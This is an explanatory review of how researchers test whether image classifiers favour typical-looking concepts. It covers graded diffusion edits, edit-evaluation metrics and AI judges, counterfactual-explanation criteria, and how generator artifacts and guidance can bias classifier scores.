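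Any smooth measurement over a full turn must peak somewhere, so the question is whether these curves peak at the most typical view. The researchers had expected animals in photographs to be mostly upright and facing the camera. The frog's curve peaks when it is upright, which fits that part of the expectation, but the stegosaurus's curve peaks when it is not facing the camera. A side view may well be typical for a stegosaurus, but nobody rated how typical the views were.

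### Why equal steps may not look equal

The guidance scale is only one way to control the strength of an edit. Another is to train a slider, which is a small set of changes to a diffusion model's weights:

new weights = original weights + strength × learned changes

A slider trained on the descriptions "brand new" and "wrecked" can gradually change the condition of a car. Some editing tools instead mix the numerical encodings of two descriptions in different proportions.

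In each case, the control is a number inside the editor, not a measure of what people see. Doubling the learned changes to a model's weights doesn't double the change in the picture, because the effect passes through many layers. In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out that their earlier method, SliderEdit, trained the editor only at the two ends of the slider. The training didn't determine how the picture changed between them, and a person's hair could suddenly switch colour. Their newer method also trains the middle. It picks two random strengths, such as 0.2 and 0.6, and trains the model to make its output at 0.4 the average of its outputs at those two.

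Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, distinguish three problems: dead zones, where moving the control barely changes the picture; jumps, where a small movement changes it a lot; and reversals, where moving the control forward partly undoes the edit. Any of these could be mistaken for a property of the classifier. A dead zone would make the class score appear to level off, and a jump would look like a threshold. A reversal that weakened the stripes would make the score appear to peak, even if the classifier's score always rises with stripe strength.

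High strengths cause further problems for any test that exaggerates a concept. In one example from *FlowSlider* (Endo, Hao and Sumi, 2026), an editor turns an autumn scene into winter, and doubling every change it makes produces unnatural edges and too much sharpening. *FlowSlider* therefore splits each change into a part that moves the picture towards the new description and a part that keeps it close to the original, and multiplies only the first part by the strength. The two parts are nearly at right angles, so increasing one has little effect on the other.

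### Saturation and even steps

Before making a series, researchers need to know how far the control can usefully go. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, estimate this by comparing how well the edited picture matches the concept with how much the picture has changed:

ratio = match with the concept's description / visible difference from the original

CLIP measures how well the picture matches the description, and another network measures the visible difference. The method tries strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and treats the largest one at which the match divided by the difference is above 1 as the point where the concept saturates. For example, if the match and difference are 0.6 and 0.4 at a strength of 4, 0.7 and 0.6 at 8, and 0.7 and 0.9 at 16, the ratios are 1.5, 1.17 and 0.78, so the usable range ends at 8. The match alone is not enough, because a badly damaged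 picture can still match the description well.

The method then fits a smooth curve to the matches and chooses new strengths whose points on the curve should be about equally far apart. Ezra and colleagues evaluate the resulting series by its range (how much the match changes between the two ends), smoothness (how evenly the match changes from picture to picture), and preservation (how little the picture changes overall).

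They tested ten concepts with 100 series each. Choosing the strengths this way raised a combined score for the three properties from 3.04 to 3.56 for their own editor, and from 2.26 to 3.11 for Concept Sliders, an earlier method that requires training for every concept. Finding the right strengths for one concept takes 390 generated pictures. The steps were still uneven, with a smoothness measure of about 0.28 for both editors, where 0 would mean equal steps.

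The saturation point marks where further editing is no longer worth the damage, so the typical strength of a smile or a stripe could be well below it. CLIP is also a neural network, so a series based on its matches may already reflect the kind of preference the experiment is supposed to test.

Serrano-Lozano and colleagues instead aim for equal amounts of visible change. They measure it with DreamSim, a network designed to predict how different two pictures look to people. If the full edit differs from the original by 0.4, a strength of 0.25 should give a picture that differs by 0.1 from the original and by 0.3 from the full edit. They trained a slider on 300 photographs to meet both conditions. The slider does not meet them perfectly, so the method then generates extra pictures where the visible change is largest and adjusts the slider's spacing.

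On 300 test edits, the size of UniSlider's steps, measured with DreamSim, varied by 65% of the average step, compared with 68% for FlowSlider and 120% for SliderEdit. In a user study with 25 people, however, UniSlider won 82.6% of comparisons for evenness and FlowSlider won 27.0%. The two methods were almost equal by DreamSim's measure, so a test of the prototype hypothesis should not rely on that measure alone. In a separate study of how much different edits changed a picture, DreamSim's distances had a correlation of 0.86 with people's judgments, compared with 0.74 for simple pixel differences.

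Adjusting the spacing cannot fix a reversal, where the edit goes backwards. When Serrano-Lozano and colleagues applied the same adjustment to SliderEdit, its steps became more even, but a measure of how often the edit reversed got worse by 34%. That measure improved by 13% for UniSlider, whose training discourages reversals.

UniSlider's control also goes no further than the editor's normal result. To exaggerate a zebra's stripes, a researcher would have to ask for exaggerated stripes and hope that the series passed through typical ones. Steps that look equal may change typicality by different amounts. A small change might make a normal ear look odd, while a much larger one might turn it into another typical ear.

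### A design that could test the peak version

In a suitable experiment, researchers would choose the photographs and concepts before running the classifier. For each photograph, they would make a series in which one concept goes from weak to typical to exaggerated, with several steps on each side of typical. Making the steps look evenly spaced would help avoid large gaps near the typical look.

People who don't know the strengths or the class scores would then rate how typical the stripes look in each picture, not the whole zebra. These ratings would determine which strength is typical. The original photograph can't be used to determine this, because its stripes may be weaker or bolder than usual.

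Finally, the researchers would record every picture's scores for the class and its main rivals, then plot the class score against both the strength of the edit and the typicality rating. They need both plots because the correlation between scores and ratings depends on how far the series goes. Suppose the five zebra pictures in the first table are rated 3, 5, 7, 5 and 3, where 7 is the most typical.

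| Shape of the response | Correlation up to the typical strength | Correlation over the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 1 | 0 |
| Levels off | 1 | 0.47 |
| Peaks at the typical strength | 1 | 1 |

If an experiment stopped at typical stripes, the scores would agree perfectly with human ratings in all three cases. Over the whole series, a score that levels off has a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, which might be mistaken for moderate support for a peak. Plotting the scores against the ratings makes the difference easy to see. Weak and exaggerated stripes that are both rated 5 get the same score if the response peaks at the typical strength, but scores of 3 and 7 if it keeps rising.

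The researchers should examine each photograph's curve before averaging. They could also align the curves at the step that people rated most typical, so that averaging does not blur a peak when the editor changes some photographs faster than others. If the ratings have two peaks, as they might for upright and hanging ears, the class score should also have two.

### How close existing studies come

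No study found so far has carried out this whole design. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing people and classifiers on the same graded pictures. The study mixed the encodings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit, and generated 300 pictures with different guidance scales and random starting points. People chose "duck" or "rabbit" for each picture, and eight ImageNet classifiers gave probabilities for the same two options.

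Both people's and classifiers' answers moved fairly smoothly from duck to rabbit. The classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" at a lower proportion than people did, and most switched more sharply. CNNs and vision transformers behaved similarly. But choosing between two animals differs from judging typicality, and the pictures stopped well short of an exaggerated rabbit. Hu and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve that can only rise, so their analysis could not have detected a peak.

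In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested many more classifiers, over 40 in total. They trained separate sliders for 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, including heavy snow, fog and a cartoon style. For each picture, they recorded the failure point, the lowest strength at which the network gives a wrong answer. Failures increased gradually with snow but suddenly with the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to the ImageNet class "comic book". If so, the score of the original class need not have fallen suddenly.

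Which network performed best also depended on the strength. With the painting style, a vision transformer did better than the other networks at low strength but worse at high strength, so a test at a single strength would have missed the reversal. In a separate test with ten classes, a ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall only at 2.0, although its class scores may have started falling earlier.

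| Study | What changed by degrees | Deliberate exaggeration | Human judgments of the series | Network's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penzel and Denzler | Fur, hair, patches and viewpoint | No | No typicality ratings | Probability or CLIP similarity |
| Hu and colleagues | Duck to rabbit | No | Choice of animal | Probability |
| Dünkel and colleagues | Weather and style | No | No typicality ratings | Accuracy |
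| Hill and colleagues | Identity of a face | Yes | No typicality ratings | Similarity of features |

Collecting enough ratings should be feasible. Twenty photographs at nine strengths each would make 180 pictures, and 30 ratings per picture would make 5,400 judgments, about a hundredth of the number Battleday and colleagues collected. The harder part is probably producing exaggerated pictures that differ from the typical ones only in the intended concept. In the 2025 version of their paper, Penzel and Denzler report that high guidance scales caused unwanted changes in pictures of hair, and that an instruction to change only the background sometimes altered the animal instead.

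## How researchers check that an edit changed only the intended concept

An edit meant to make a zebra's stripes less typical can go wrong in several ways, so a check has to answer four separate questions:

1. Did the stripes change as requested?
2. Did everything else stay the same?
3. Does the picture still look like a real photograph?
4. Do people now find the stripes less typical?

An editor that returns the photograph unchanged fails on the first question but passes on the second and third. An editor that draws a different zebra with crooked stripes may fail only on the second. Researchers can't answer any of these questions from the classifier's response, such as a drop in class probability.

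### Measuring how much a picture changed

The simplest tools compare the edited image with the original. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on the average squared difference between matching pixels, and a higher value means a smaller difference. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from each image. *LMM4Edit* (2025) reports how strongly these measures correlate with people's ratings of edited images.

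| Measure | Visual quality | Followed the instruction | Preserved the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| LPIPS (one version) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

LPIPS is fairly good at measuring whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, but neither measure shows whether the editor made the requested change. An untouched copy of the photograph would get a perfect score on both. *Learning Action and Reasoning-Centric Image Editing from Videos and Simulations* (2024) argues that similarity measures mostly reward copying. In one of its tests, CLIP feature similarity correlated only weakly (0.098) with human judgments of edits.

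A measure that covers the whole picture also counts the requested change as damage. *CoCoEdit* (2026) avoids this by calculating PSNR only outside a mask that covers the edited object. In its results, extra training with Edit-R1 raised an AI judge's average rating of one editor from 6.29 to 7.11. But PSNR outside the mask fell from 24.2 to 19.0 decibels, so the squared pixel difference roughly tripled. People ranked the retrained editor's results below the original's.

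Researchers need different measures to check whether an edited picture looks realistic. A common one, FID, compares the statistics of a whole set of pictures with those of real photographs, so it can't show whether a particular edit looks real. Other measures rate the quality of single pictures. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, used one of these to compare two groups of generated images, which had almost equal averages (76.3 and 76.2). This kind of comparison can show whether the atypical versions look more artificial than the typical ones. However, a quality measure may give a high rating to a sharp, well-lit picture with an anatomical error, such as a zebra with five legs.

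### Image-text similarity and AI judges

To check whether the concept changed, researchers can use CLIP to measure how well the edited picture matches a description such as "a zebra with crooked stripes". This score doesn't depend on the original photograph, so a different zebra could score just as well. *Preserve or Modify?* (2024) asked people to choose between two edits of the same picture. In three tests, people chose the edit that scored as more similar to the description 49%, 40% and 32% of the time, no better than guessing. They chose the edit that scored as more similar to the original 73% to 86% of the time, but the edits in these tests did not differ much from the originals.

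*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in words, to check a series of gradual edits to objects. The model compares the pictures before and after each step and checks whether the change is clearly visible and whether anything else changed, such as the shape when the instruction mentioned only colour. If the model rejects an edit, it rewrites the instruction and the editor tries again, up to ten times.

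Retrying produces more good edits, but it also gives the judge more chances to accept a bad one. Suppose an editor can't make the requested change, and the judge accepts 10% of failed edits. The chance that it accepts at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Current models often make the opposite mistake, at least when a part is missing. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from each object they tested, such as a bicycle's handlebar, to produce 452 edited photographs. They then asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models were right about 94% to 100% of the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" for only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. Three people who did not know which photographs were edited answered correctly 97.6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors people, because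 the researchers redid any edit that at least two of the three got wrong.

If used to check removals, these models would reject about half of the successful edits. They received only one image at a time, so a model that also receives the original might do better. The errors are still worrying for research on typicality, since a model that reports a missing handlebar because bicycles normally have one may also overlook an unusual handlebar.

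Judges that see both pictures have other weaknesses. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five of them by changing things that should not affect how well an edit followed its instruction. When the researchers swapped the order of two competing edits, one judge reversed 60.9% of its preferences, compared with 10.5% when they repeated the question unchanged. Telling the judges that most other evaluators liked an edit raised their ratings. Some visual additions also changed the ratings, and a sticker covering at most 4% of the picture had a larger effect than brightening the whole image. In a test of whether an edit changed only one concept, though, a judge should lower its rating for an unrequested sticker.

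Huang and colleagues also show how to measure a judge's error rate. They counted false alarms by giving their checking models pictures with no added change, and missed failures by giving them pictures in which they had partly undone or blurred the edit. Researchers could do the same with any judge before relying on it.

### Human raters

Researchers still test automatic measures against human judgments, but the result depends on what the raters are asked. For *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 20 experts rated 5,120 edited images on three separate five-point scales: visual quality, how well the edit followed the instruction, and how well it preserved the rest of the image. Ratings for following the instruction varied more than the other two, so a single overall rating would have hidden much of the difference between edits.

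A simple vote on whether an edit succeeded has a similar problem because, as *VETO* (2026) points out, raters can agree that an edit failed but give different reasons. The reasons matter because an edit that leaves the stripes unchanged will make the effect of typicality look too small, while one that also changes the background could make it look too large.

### Checking where the picture changed

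Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, combine a mask with a minimum and a maximum amount of change. They wanted to know whether vision-language models explain their answers accurately. In one case, a model explained that it had recognised rugby from the oval ball. The researchers had an editor replace the ball with a round one, and the model still answered "rugby" and still described the ball as oval. That result means something only if the ball really changed, so every edit goes through an automatic check:

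1. A language model reads the instruction and identifies the object to change.
2. A detector finds the object, and a second network traces its outline. They normally use the original picture, but if the edit adds an object, they use the edited one. Widening the outline slightly gives the mask.
3. The program lines up the two pictures, so that a small shift of the whole image does not count as a change.
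4. It marks each pixel as changed if the colour and edges there, or the local structure, differ by more than a set amount.
5. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask changed and less than 30% of those outside it did.

If an edit fails, the editor gets one more try, which rescues about 20% of the failures. The researchers exclude the rest.

To test the automatic check, researchers had two people judge whether each of 128 edits was valid. The check agreed with one person on 89.8% of the edits and with the other on 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%. By this measure, the check is about as reliable as a person, although agreement can be high simply because most edits are valid. For example, if a person judged 115 of the 128 edits valid, a check that accepted every edit would also agree with that person 89.8% of the time.

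The limits are also loose for an experiment on a single concept. Suppose a picture has 100,000 pixels and the mask covers 5,000 of them. An edit that changes 600 pixels inside the mask (12%) and 28,000 outside it (29.5%) would pass, even though 98% of the changed pixels are outside the mask. This matters less for the question Ding and colleagues ask, because a slightly different background rarely affects whether a ball is oval, but it could easily change a class score.

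Stricter limits would help catch unintended changes to the background, but not those inside the mask. To edit a zebra's stripes, the mask would have to cover most of the animal, so a change in the zebra's shape or brightness would count as a successful edit of the stripes. A subtle change in typicality could fall short of 10% and count as a failed edit. Lining up the pictures might also hide an edit that slightly lengthens an ear, by warping the ear back to its original shape.

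### Three criteria for counterfactual images

Other researchers judge edits by what the edits reveal about a classifier. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) studied programs that edit a picture until a classifier changes its answer, so that people can see what the answer depended on. They argue that earlier researchers focused too much on realistic pictures and small changes. A faint change to many unrelated pixels may be smaller than a clear change to a person's mouth, but it explains much less. They propose three criteria instead.

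*Fidelity* means that the edit reflects how the classifier generally works and does not exploit a quirk. The main measure is the non-adversarial rate. The researchers train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and calculate

non-adversarial rate = edits that change both networks' answers / edits that change the first network's answer

A second measure, the dominant rate, applies to classifiers that can use either of two features. If a classifier follows the background in 80% of cases where the features conflict, but only 60% of the edits change the background, the dominant rate is 60/80, or 75%.

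*Understandability* means that few things change. Another network measures meaningful attributes in both pictures, such as 40 attributes of a face, and the researchers calculate

sparsity = 1 − average size of the other changes / size of the largest change

If hair colour changes by 8 and two other attributes change by 1 each, the sparsity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If the other two change by 6 each, the sparsity is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25.

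*Sufficiency* means that the edits reveal the different things the classifier relies on. The program edits each picture in two ways, and the diversity score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of attribute changes. The score is 0 if both edits darken the hair and 1 if they change unrelated attributes.

In one experiment, the researchers added a small copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it tended to appear with smiles, and a ResNet-18 learned to use the tag. The table gives the results, as percentages, for four editing programs, including the researchers' own, SCE.

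| Program | Answers changed | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 72.5 | 30.9 |

DiME changed the classifier's answer for most pictures, but only about one in eight of those edits also worked on the second network. The comparison in the table probably favours SCE somewhat, because SCE searches for its edits using an imitation of the classifier that is much like the one in the test.

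Sparsity is the most useful of these measures for testing the prototype hypothesis, because it comes closest to measuring whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. It still misses changes that the network does not measure, such as a different background behind a face. Fidelity would be a poor way to select edits, because keeping only those that change the classifier's answer is as circular as keeping only those that raise a score.

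### A meaningless pattern can pass

In a later paper, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) object that these criteria are mostly measured with networks, and that a single meaningless pattern of pixels can fool every classifier trained on the same data. Suppose such a pattern makes networks respond to a brown-haired person as if the person were blond, although a human viewer would still see brown hair. The outputs of the classifier and its imitation both change, so the edit passes the test of fidelity. If the pattern also fools the network that measures attributes, that network detects a change only in hair colour, and the edit gets a high sparsity score.

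A program could exploit some measures even more simply, by replacing every photograph with the same typical picture of the other class. Both networks would change their answers every time, although the program had not edited anything.

The proposed remedy is to test whether the edits can teach a classifier something about real photographs. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a student classifier on pictures with a misleading clue. In one set of faces, for example, a person's sex predicts whether the label is "blond" 98% of the time.
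2. An editing program changes pictures until the student's answer changes.
3. A teacher, usually a classifier trained without the misleading clue, checks whether the hair colour itself changed. If it did, the teacher discards the edit. If only the misleading clue changed, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.
4. The student trains on the enlarged set. The researchers then measure its accuracy on real pictures in which the clue no longer helps, giving every combination of label and clue equal weight.

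The result is called the gain:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

In a task with crocodiles and lizards, accuracy rose from 57% to 64%, which eliminated about 16% of the errors (7/43). A meaningless pattern should produce no gain, because real photographs do not contain it. Even if the student learned to ignore the pattern, it would not classify real photographs any better.

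The 2026 paper compares SCE with DiDAE, a newer program that moves a picture's features along one meaningful direction at a time. The ranking depends on the measure, as the table shows (values in percent).

| Pictures | Non-adversarial rate, DiDAE | Non-adversarial rate, SCE | Gain, DiDAE | Gain, SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (blond hair) | 82.7 | 96.5 | 35.5 | 23.4 |
| Tissue samples (tumours) | 61.7 | 78.9 | 35.0 | 22.2 |
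| Artificial squares | 84.3 | 93.4 | 77.0 | 90.6 |

SCE has the higher non-adversarial rate in all three cases, but DiDAE has the higher gain for faces and tissue samples. The pictures suggest that this happened for faces because SCE often painted masks and odd textures on them, which changed both networks' predictions without looking like a change of hair colour or sex. The result for tissue samples is less certain, because DiDAE's gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run.

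The gain also depends on how the teacher judges the edits and on the kind of student. In one run with faces, DiDAE's gain was 32.7% when the teacher judged each edit separately, but 20.9% when it judged groups of edits together. With a different kind of student, the gain was 70.6%. Bender and colleagues call the measure coarse and note that a few good edits may be enough for a large gain on a simple task. The measure is therefore better for comparing editing programs than for deciding whether a particular edit is valid. They also say that their evaluation lacks a study in which people judge unselected edits without knowing which program made them.

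### When the edit is valid but typicality is unknown

Suppose an editor makes a zebra's stripes wavier and changes nothing else. If people find the wavy stripes just as typical as the original ones, the edit can't test the prototype hypothesis, even if the picture looks real, human raters agree that the editor followed the instruction, and training on similar edits makes a student classifier more accurate. An unchanged class score would wrongly look like evidence against the hypothesis.

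Asking the editor for "more typical stripes" does not guarantee that the stripes become more typical. The original stripes may already be as typical as possible, or the editor may make them bolder than people consider normal. The three scales that Gao and colleagues used would not detect either problem, because none of them measures typicality. Student accuracy would not detect them either, since varied stripes could help a student whether or not people found them unusual.

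AI judges are a risky substitute for human ratings, because typicality can distort their judgments of other features. Roy and colleagues tested this with pairs of generated pictures. For a description of a bird on a rock with a tree stump behind it, one picture might show a penguin with the stump in the right place, and the other a robin with the stump in the wrong place. Only the penguin picture fits the description. For pictures of animals, the majority of human raters chose the correct picture 91% of the time. GPT-5 gave it the higher score 56% of the time, and CLIP's similarity measure did so 25% of the time.

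A measure unaffected by the stump or the kind of bird would be right about half the time. CLIP scored much lower, which suggests that it favoured the more typical animal. These pairs compare typical and atypical kinds of animal, so the bias might be weaker for typical and atypical ears on the same animal. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.

Even a moderate bias in the judge could distort which edits reach the classifier. Suppose an editor produces 80 good edits that make a concept more typical and 80 that make it less typical. If the judge accepts 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, 72 typical and 40 atypical edits remain. The remaining atypical edits are probably the least unusual ones, so the experiment would underestimate any effect of typicality. If the judge and the classifier learned from similar photographs, the judge might also tend to reject the pictures that the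 classifier would score lowest.

Human ratings of the concept's typicality avoid this problem, and they are also needed to test the peak version. The study must have enough raters to detect a realistic change. If individual ratings on a seven-point scale typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, and separate groups of 30 people rate the two pictures, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 0.76 points, so a shift from 5.5 to 5.0 would be too small to detect in a single pair. Averaging over 50 such pairs with different raters would reduce the margin to about 0.11 points.

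## Whether the classifier reacts to the concept or to traces of the editing

Even if people agree that an editor made a zebra's stripes less typical and changed nothing else, the class score could fall because of pixel changes they cannot see. Human raters and masks catch visible or large changes, but a classifier computes its scores from exact pixel values, and many generative editors alter nearly all of them.

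### How a small edit changes the whole picture

In many editors based on diffusion models, an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, first compresses the picture into a smaller set of numbers. The diffusion model changes those numbers, and the autoencoder then turns them back into pixels. Even if the diffusion model changes only a small region, the autoencoder rebuilds the whole picture.

The rebuilt picture is usually a little too smooth. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain that random noise from a camera's sensor does not fit into the compressed version, and that the autoencoder is trained to keep squared errors small. If the noise in a pixel is equally likely to be +3 or −3, guessing 0 always gives a squared error of 9, while guessing +3 gives either 0 or 36, which averages 18. The autoencoder therefore does best by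 leaving the noise out.

Nebioglu and colleagues measured how editing changed the fine patterns in the background and found that the autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of the change. They also found that a network trained to detect generated images labelled 91% of real photographs as generated after they had been passed through the autoencoder without any editing.

The edited region has further traces. According to *Order within Chaos* (2026), generated regions contain even less fine random variation than the rebuilt background, and a seam can appear where the two meet. Resampling can also leave traces, as in the study by Zaigrajew and colleagues, where some edited images differed in resolution from the originals.

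Such changes can affect ordinary classifiers too. *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018) reports that ImageNet classifiers were less accurate on images that had only passed through an autoencoder. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) describes a similar test with chest X-rays and the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion. A CNN's features for the original and rebuilt X-rays were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98. But the chance that the network ranked an X-ray with a lung lesion above one without fell from 0.766 to 0.728, so detection of one class can get meaningfully worse even when the features are very similar overall.

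A network can also learn to recognise the traces very well. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained to separate ImageNet photographs from generated images identified 96.19% of the generated ones. This shows that the images contain detectable traces, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier is not trained to find them and may not use them.

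### Deleted pixels and blank patches

The problem predates generative editors. Researchers have long tested which parts of a picture matter to a classifier by deleting pixels and measuring how much its accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that accuracy could fall because the deleted pixels held useful information or because the damaged picture is unlike anything in the training set.

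In one experiment, replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained from scratch on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

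Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and the test pictures before training a new network. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, four of which were informative. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it fell only once they began deleting the informative ones.

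Retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and it may learn to use information that the original ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a method deletes exactly the pixels of a zebra, for example, the hole is still shaped like a zebra. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a bias that depends on how blurry a map of important pixels is. Retraining would be especially unhelpful for testing the prototype hypothesis, because a network trained on pictures with unusual stripes might lose the preference that the experiment is meant to detect.

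Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures to see how a classifier's predictions changed. Depending on which squares were missing, a ResNet-50 classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Over many pictures, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed rapidly even when the researchers removed the least important regions first. With a quarter of the picture missing, the predictions had little connection to what was still visible.

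Other fillings did not solve the problem. Average and random colours gave similar results, while blurring the squares reduced the bias but left some of the original information visible. Jain and colleagues also tested eight fill colours with LIME, a method that estimates the importance of each image region by blanking out regions. For the ResNet-50, the regions that seemed important with one colour matched those for another colour barely better than randomly chosen regions would.

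A vision transformer can avoid this problem by leaving out some of a picture's patches. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. Leaving out patches can remove a region, but it cannot make a concept less typical, because that requires putting something new in the region's place.

### Real and generated pictures inside a CNN

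A generative editor fills the region with something plausible instead of leaving a black square. However, *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) found that generated pictures often activate a network's neurons less strongly than photographs do.

They trained InceptionV3 to recognise scenes in photographs from the SUN2012 collection. They then analysed a late layer of 64 neurons and labelled 25 of them by what activated them, such as "bathtub" or "skyscraper". Next, they generated two counterparts of each test photograph. For the text-guided version, Stable Diffusion XL received only the type of scene and a list of its objects. For the structure-guided version, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 also received the photograph and preserved most of its layout.

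Sen Sarma and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly active if it reached at least 80% of its highest activation for any of the photographs. They tested four hypotheses:

1. Photographs strongly activate more neurons than generated pictures do.
2. Photographs produce higher activations in relevant labelled neurons. A neuron is relevant if its label matches an object in the photograph or, in a separate analysis, if the photograph strongly activates it.
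3. Among the neurons that a photograph strongly activates, fewer are strongly active for its generated counterpart.
4. Photographs strongly activate more of the labelled neurons.

They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between pairs by size and checks whether one direction predominates. The effect size is

effect size = (ranks in favour of photographs − ranks in favour of generated pictures) / sum of all ranks

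If four pairs differ by 4, 3, 2 and −1, their ranks by absolute size are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the effect size is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A value of 0 means no tendency either way, and 1 means every difference favours the photographs.

All four hypotheses passed the test for both kinds of generated picture. To find out whether poor image quality could explain these results, the researchers repeated the tests with compressed (JPEG) and blurred copies of the photographs. The table gives the effect sizes.

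| What the test compares | Text-guided | Structure-guided | JPEG | Mild blur | Medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strongly active neurons | 0.199 | 0.362 | −0.164 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Activation of neurons whose label matches an object | 0.423 | 0.664 | −0.069 | 0.034 | 0.205 |
| Activation of labelled neurons that the photograph strongly activates | 0.987 | 0.969 | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.691 |
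| Number of the photograph's strongly active neurons that stay strongly active | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Number of strongly active labelled neurons | 0.292 | 0.418 | −0.086 | 0.045 | 0.210 |

The values of 1.000 follow from how the test works. It considers only neurons that are strongly active for the photograph, so a changed picture can lose some of them but can't gain any. Even mild blur gets the maximum value. Selecting neurons this way also inflates the values in the row above.

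The other three rows are better evidence. JPEG compression and mild blur had little effect or made the altered copies activate the neurons slightly more, while both kinds of generated picture activated them less than photographs did. Medium blur also had a clear effect, so loss of detail could explain part of the difference.

The differences in the number of strongly active neurons were small. About half of the 793 pairs showed no difference. Among the rest, photographs strongly activated an average of 0.54 more neurons than text-guided pictures and 0.79 more than structure-guided ones.

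Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet50V2 and photographs from another collection, ADE20K, using both Stable Diffusion and a newer generator, FLUX.1. The results again supported all four hypotheses. For neurons whose label matched an object, the effect sizes were 0.568 and 0.523 for text-guided pictures from the two generators, but only 0.186 and 0.211 for structure-guided ones. In the first experiment, the structure-guided pictures had differed more from the photographs, perhaps because Stable Diffusion visibly distorted some low-resolution originals.

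These results do not isolate the effect of editing traces. A text-guided picture shows a different room or street, with objects of different sizes in different places, and any of these differences could change the activations. Structure-guided pictures are closer to concept edits, but they also alter some content. The study measured activations, not class scores. Still, if generated material tends to activate a classifier's neurons less strongly, comparing an edited zebra with the original photograph will make unusual stripes seem to lower the score more than they do.

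### When the whole picture becomes more typical

Generators can also bias an experiment in favour of the prototype hypothesis by making everything in a picture more typical. The likely cause is guidance, which makes a picture match its description more closely.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) describes an early version of guidance, in which a classifier trained on ImageNet steers the diffusion model. Stronger steering makes the model favor pictures that the classifier scores as the best fit for the class, which improves quality but reduces variety. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced the version behind the guidance scale in Penzel and Denzler's experiments. It needs no separate classifier, but stronger guidance similarly improves quality and reduces variety.

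Both methods roughly follow this rule:

chance of a picture ∝ how common it is × (probability of the description given the picture)^g

Here g is the strength of the guidance. Suppose ordinary and odd-looking zebras are equally common, and the description "zebra" has a probability of 0.9 given a picture of an ordinary one and 0.6 given a picture of an odd one. With g = 1, 60% of the generated zebras look ordinary. With g = 5, the figure is 0.9⁵/(0.9⁵ + 0.6⁵), or 88%. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) uses a version of this rule to explain why guidance suppresses rare kinds of picture.

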